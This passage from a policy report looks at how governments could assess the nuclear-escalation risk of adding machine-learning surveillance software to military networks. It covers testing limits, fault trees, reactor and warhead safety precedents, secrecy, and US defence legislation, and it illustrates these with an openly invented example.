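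The version with the analyst would also save lives if either of two assumptions were wrong. If the software removed no nuclear risk, this version would still save 28 lives a year, while the version without him would lead to 44 more deaths. If the last two steps in the first branch were each three times as likely as assumed, the version with the analyst would still save 14 lives a year. If both assumptions were wrong, it would lead to 36 more deaths a year. The assessors should report this last result too, so that the minister knows the benefit depends on at least one of the assumptions being right.

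### Why testing can't settle the number

The 3/*n* limit applies here too. After *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because a system with failure rate *p* passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4.7 million in total.

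Testing three million images at 1,000 a day would take more than eight years. The images would have to be independent of one another and representative of a war that hasn't happened. Any update to the model could also invalidate the results, and developers release new frontier models many times a year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Even then, the testers would have measured only how often the software misreads an image, and they would need millions of years to measure a yearly probability of nuclear war directly.

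Testing safeguards separately is much more practical than testing them together, but it can miss failures they share. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 times. Testers need about 300 trials to check each of them, or 900 in all. If the safeguards fail independently, all three fail together only once in a million times. But if one in ten failures of the first safeguard also disables the other two, for example because all three rely on the same model, the joint failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The 900 trials wouldn't reveal this, because each tests only one safeguard.

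Fault trees help find such connections. A fault tree starts with the bad outcome, such as a nuclear commander believing that six launchers are about to fire, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. An engineer who drew one for the bridge would have found two sightings near the top of the tree that both depended on the same set of training images. Drawing the tree requires no probabilities, and it may be the most valuable part of the exercise.

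The command could use exercises to measure what people do, sending its staff false reports without warning and counting how many they catch. If the staff caught 300 in a row, the command could be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 100, the figure assumed for the analyst. One headquarters receiving two such reports a week would need nearly three years, but ten together could do it in about four months if their staffs were similar. The result would probably be too optimistic, though, because officers in an exercise are more suspicious than usual and aren't afraid of being attacked.

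Red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would, are good at finding weaknesses that ordinary trials miss. They can't measure how often a system fails, because they deliberately look for the worst cases, and a team that finds nothing may just have lacked imagination. Under US law, the Pentagon must give Congress a specified certification before abolishing certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

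Staged deployment provides realistic data while limiting the damage from errors. The command could first run the software alongside its analysts, with nobody acting on the results, then let one army unit use it, and only later allow reports to reach the nuclear headquarters. For each stage, it would need to decide in advance what failure rate would make it stop. These trials would probably all take place in peacetime, so a system could pass every stage and then fail in the first week of a war. The command therefore also needs to be able to switch the system off without losing the surveillance it had before.

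### Lessons from reactors and warheads

Civil nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem for half a century. Saltini and Pan recount that American regulators at first required several redundant safety features without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced event trees and fault trees, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to expand its research into them. By 1986 the commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

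Engineers can't observe a reactor for a million years, so they calculate the figure from the failure rates of its parts. This works fairly well for pumps and valves, because thousands of them have run for decades. It works much less well for surveillance, because learned models change too quickly to build up such a record and adversaries look for inputs that make them fail. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak on human error and safety culture, which is why regulators also require layers of backups. They also accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence, or unacceptable even at the lowest level achievable.

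The suggested limit of 1 in 10 million is also hard to justify from the reactor benchmark. It is ten times stricter, but a nuclear war could kill far more than ten times as many people as a reactor accident. If a war killed 100 million people, the limit would still allow ten expected deaths a year. The limit would be useful mainly because governments could agree on it, much as a speed limit is useful even though no calculation shows that it should be exactly 50.

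Nuclear warheads are another possible model. Under American design criteria dating from 1968, the chance that faulty components cause a nuclear explosion must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Designers rely on simple physical features, rather than tests of a billion warheads, to show that a weapon meets these limits. One component must receive a specific signal before it lets through the electricity that would fire the warhead. Another fails early in a fire, disabling the warhead before the heat can damage the first component.

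A learned model has no comparable feature, but engineers can put a simple barrier around it. A program of a few hundred lines could block any report from reaching a nuclear headquarters until an analyst had opened the original image. Testers could check that program thoroughly, and its reliability wouldn't depend on how the model worked. The approach used for warheads therefore supports spending less effort on proving the model safe and more on limiting the effects of its errors.

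Surety also depends on people. In an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points to the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the United States vets those who work with its nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that the programme has had lapses, but thinks it will need to expand as AI enters nuclear command. Entanglement makes it hard to say how far it should reach. The officer who summarised the launcher reports at the bridge, for example, had no nuclear job, so the programme would probably not have covered him.

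### Secrecy, interest and delay

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to this kind of assessment. The people who assess an army's network may not be allowed to know how a nuclear headquarters uses the network's reports, and the nuclear staff may not know which model produced them. The two groups could split the work, with the army's assessors measuring the rate of false reports leaving the network and the nuclear staff deciding what rate they could tolerate and sharing only that figure. Outsiders would still have to trust the result without being able to check it.

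Company secrecy can also hinder assessment. Tech Policy Press notes that the Army licenses the Maven Smart System from Palantir, which owns it, and argues that such arrangements discourage the military from building the expertise to understand and reduce the risks. If assessors don't know what data a supplier used for training, they can't check whether two models share it. Buyers should demand that information before signing the contract, while the supplier still has a reason to agree.

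Assessors may also want a particular answer. Under the Federation's memo, STRATCOM would help write the framework and apply it, and its former commander had already told the Senate that the command "will use" machine learning. STRATCOM knows most about nuclear operations, so excluding it would be foolish, but it shouldn't make the final decision. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted and regulated civil nuclear power. The Pentagon's operational testing office or Congress's auditors could provide a similar independent check if they had enough staff with security clearances. The memo also proposes giving AI specialists a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon's and the Energy Department's work on the arsenal. That would add expertise but not independence, because one of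 the two new members would be the office that also applies the framework.

Of the objections to assessing AI before deployment, the Pentagon's leadership takes delay most seriously. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be true in some cases. A model that protects soldiers from missiles can't save anyone until it is approved, and a rival may deploy its own in the meantime.

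In the invented network, the version without the analyst would save six lives a year on balance, so delaying it six months for an assessment would lose three. If the assessment led the command to add the analyst, that change would save 72 lives a year. A war would make both the software and the nuclear risk more urgent, because the conventional benefit and the danger from a false report both depend on there being a war. The case for deploying quickly is much stronger when the software sends nothing to a nuclear staff and doesn't help to find nuclear forces. Assessors could clear such systems in days and spend months on the others.

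Nuclear crises provide another reason for caution about speed. A panelist at the Federation's 2026 roundtable argued that slow responses can calm a crisis, because diplomacy and other human channels take time. Assessors would miss this if they counted every minute saved as a benefit.

### When the answer should be yes

An assessment should favour deployment when realistic trials have shown the benefit, no cheaper or safer method would provide it, and the net benefit stays positive across the range of nuclear risk that informed people consider plausible. The case is much stronger if people have time to check the output and the command can withdraw the software without harm. Software that predicts when a radar's cooling pump will fail would usually pass. The regional network with its analyst would also pass for a government that accepted most of the invented figures, but a more pessimistic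 government could reasonably refuse it.

When the result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate within a factor of ten, the assessors should say so and look for a design that depends on it less. In the example, the command could keep the software's output inside the army until exercises showed that the analyst's check worked. This would still save most of the 60 lives a year while the command learned more about the rest.

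### What governments require

No government is publicly known to require an assessment of nuclear risk before it adds machine learning to a conventional surveillance system. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics even for AI within nuclear command. Other nuclear-armed states publish very little, so they could have secret rules.

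The United States has since adopted a more general requirement. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the level of scrutiny will depend on a model's "ultimate use case-based risk", a phrase the act doesn't define. If the ultimate use included a nuclear headquarters reading an army's summary, the act could require much of the assessment an entangled system needs. If it meant the use named in the contract, the software at the bridge would be assessed as a tool for finding vehicles.

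A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer users. The cut-off could easily exclude a planning tool for a small nuclear staff while including a widely used program for drafting emails.

Other parts of the act come closer to weighing costs against benefits. When the Pentagon sets security requirements for AI contractors, it must compare the benefit of reducing security risks with the cost of slowing AI down. A steering committee on advanced AI must also produce what DefenseScoop (2025) calls a "risk-informed strategy", including how commanders would keep oversight and how people could override the software. Its report is due in January 2027, but by the end of June 2026 Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed.

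According to the Congressional Research Service, the act requires policies for testing common uses of AI by the intelligence agencies for safety, trustworthiness and other qualities. This could matter more for entanglement than the Pentagon's framework, because intelligence reports are a likely route for errors. Congress also limited spending on CJADC2, the programme to connect sensors and commanders, until the Pentagon provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. The summary of the provision does not mention any requirement to identify which nuclear users the new connections reach, though this condition would have been a natural place for one.

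Proposals for fiscal 2027 would gather better evidence but would not require an assessment of entanglement. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would create a record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful for event trees because they show how often a safeguard had to catch an error. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes a House plan that combines incident reporting with a framework for deploying AI models faster. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published in October, describes a separate bill that would direct the Pentagon to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

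The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could adopt the most advanced AI models quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the Pentagon's assessment framework is due.
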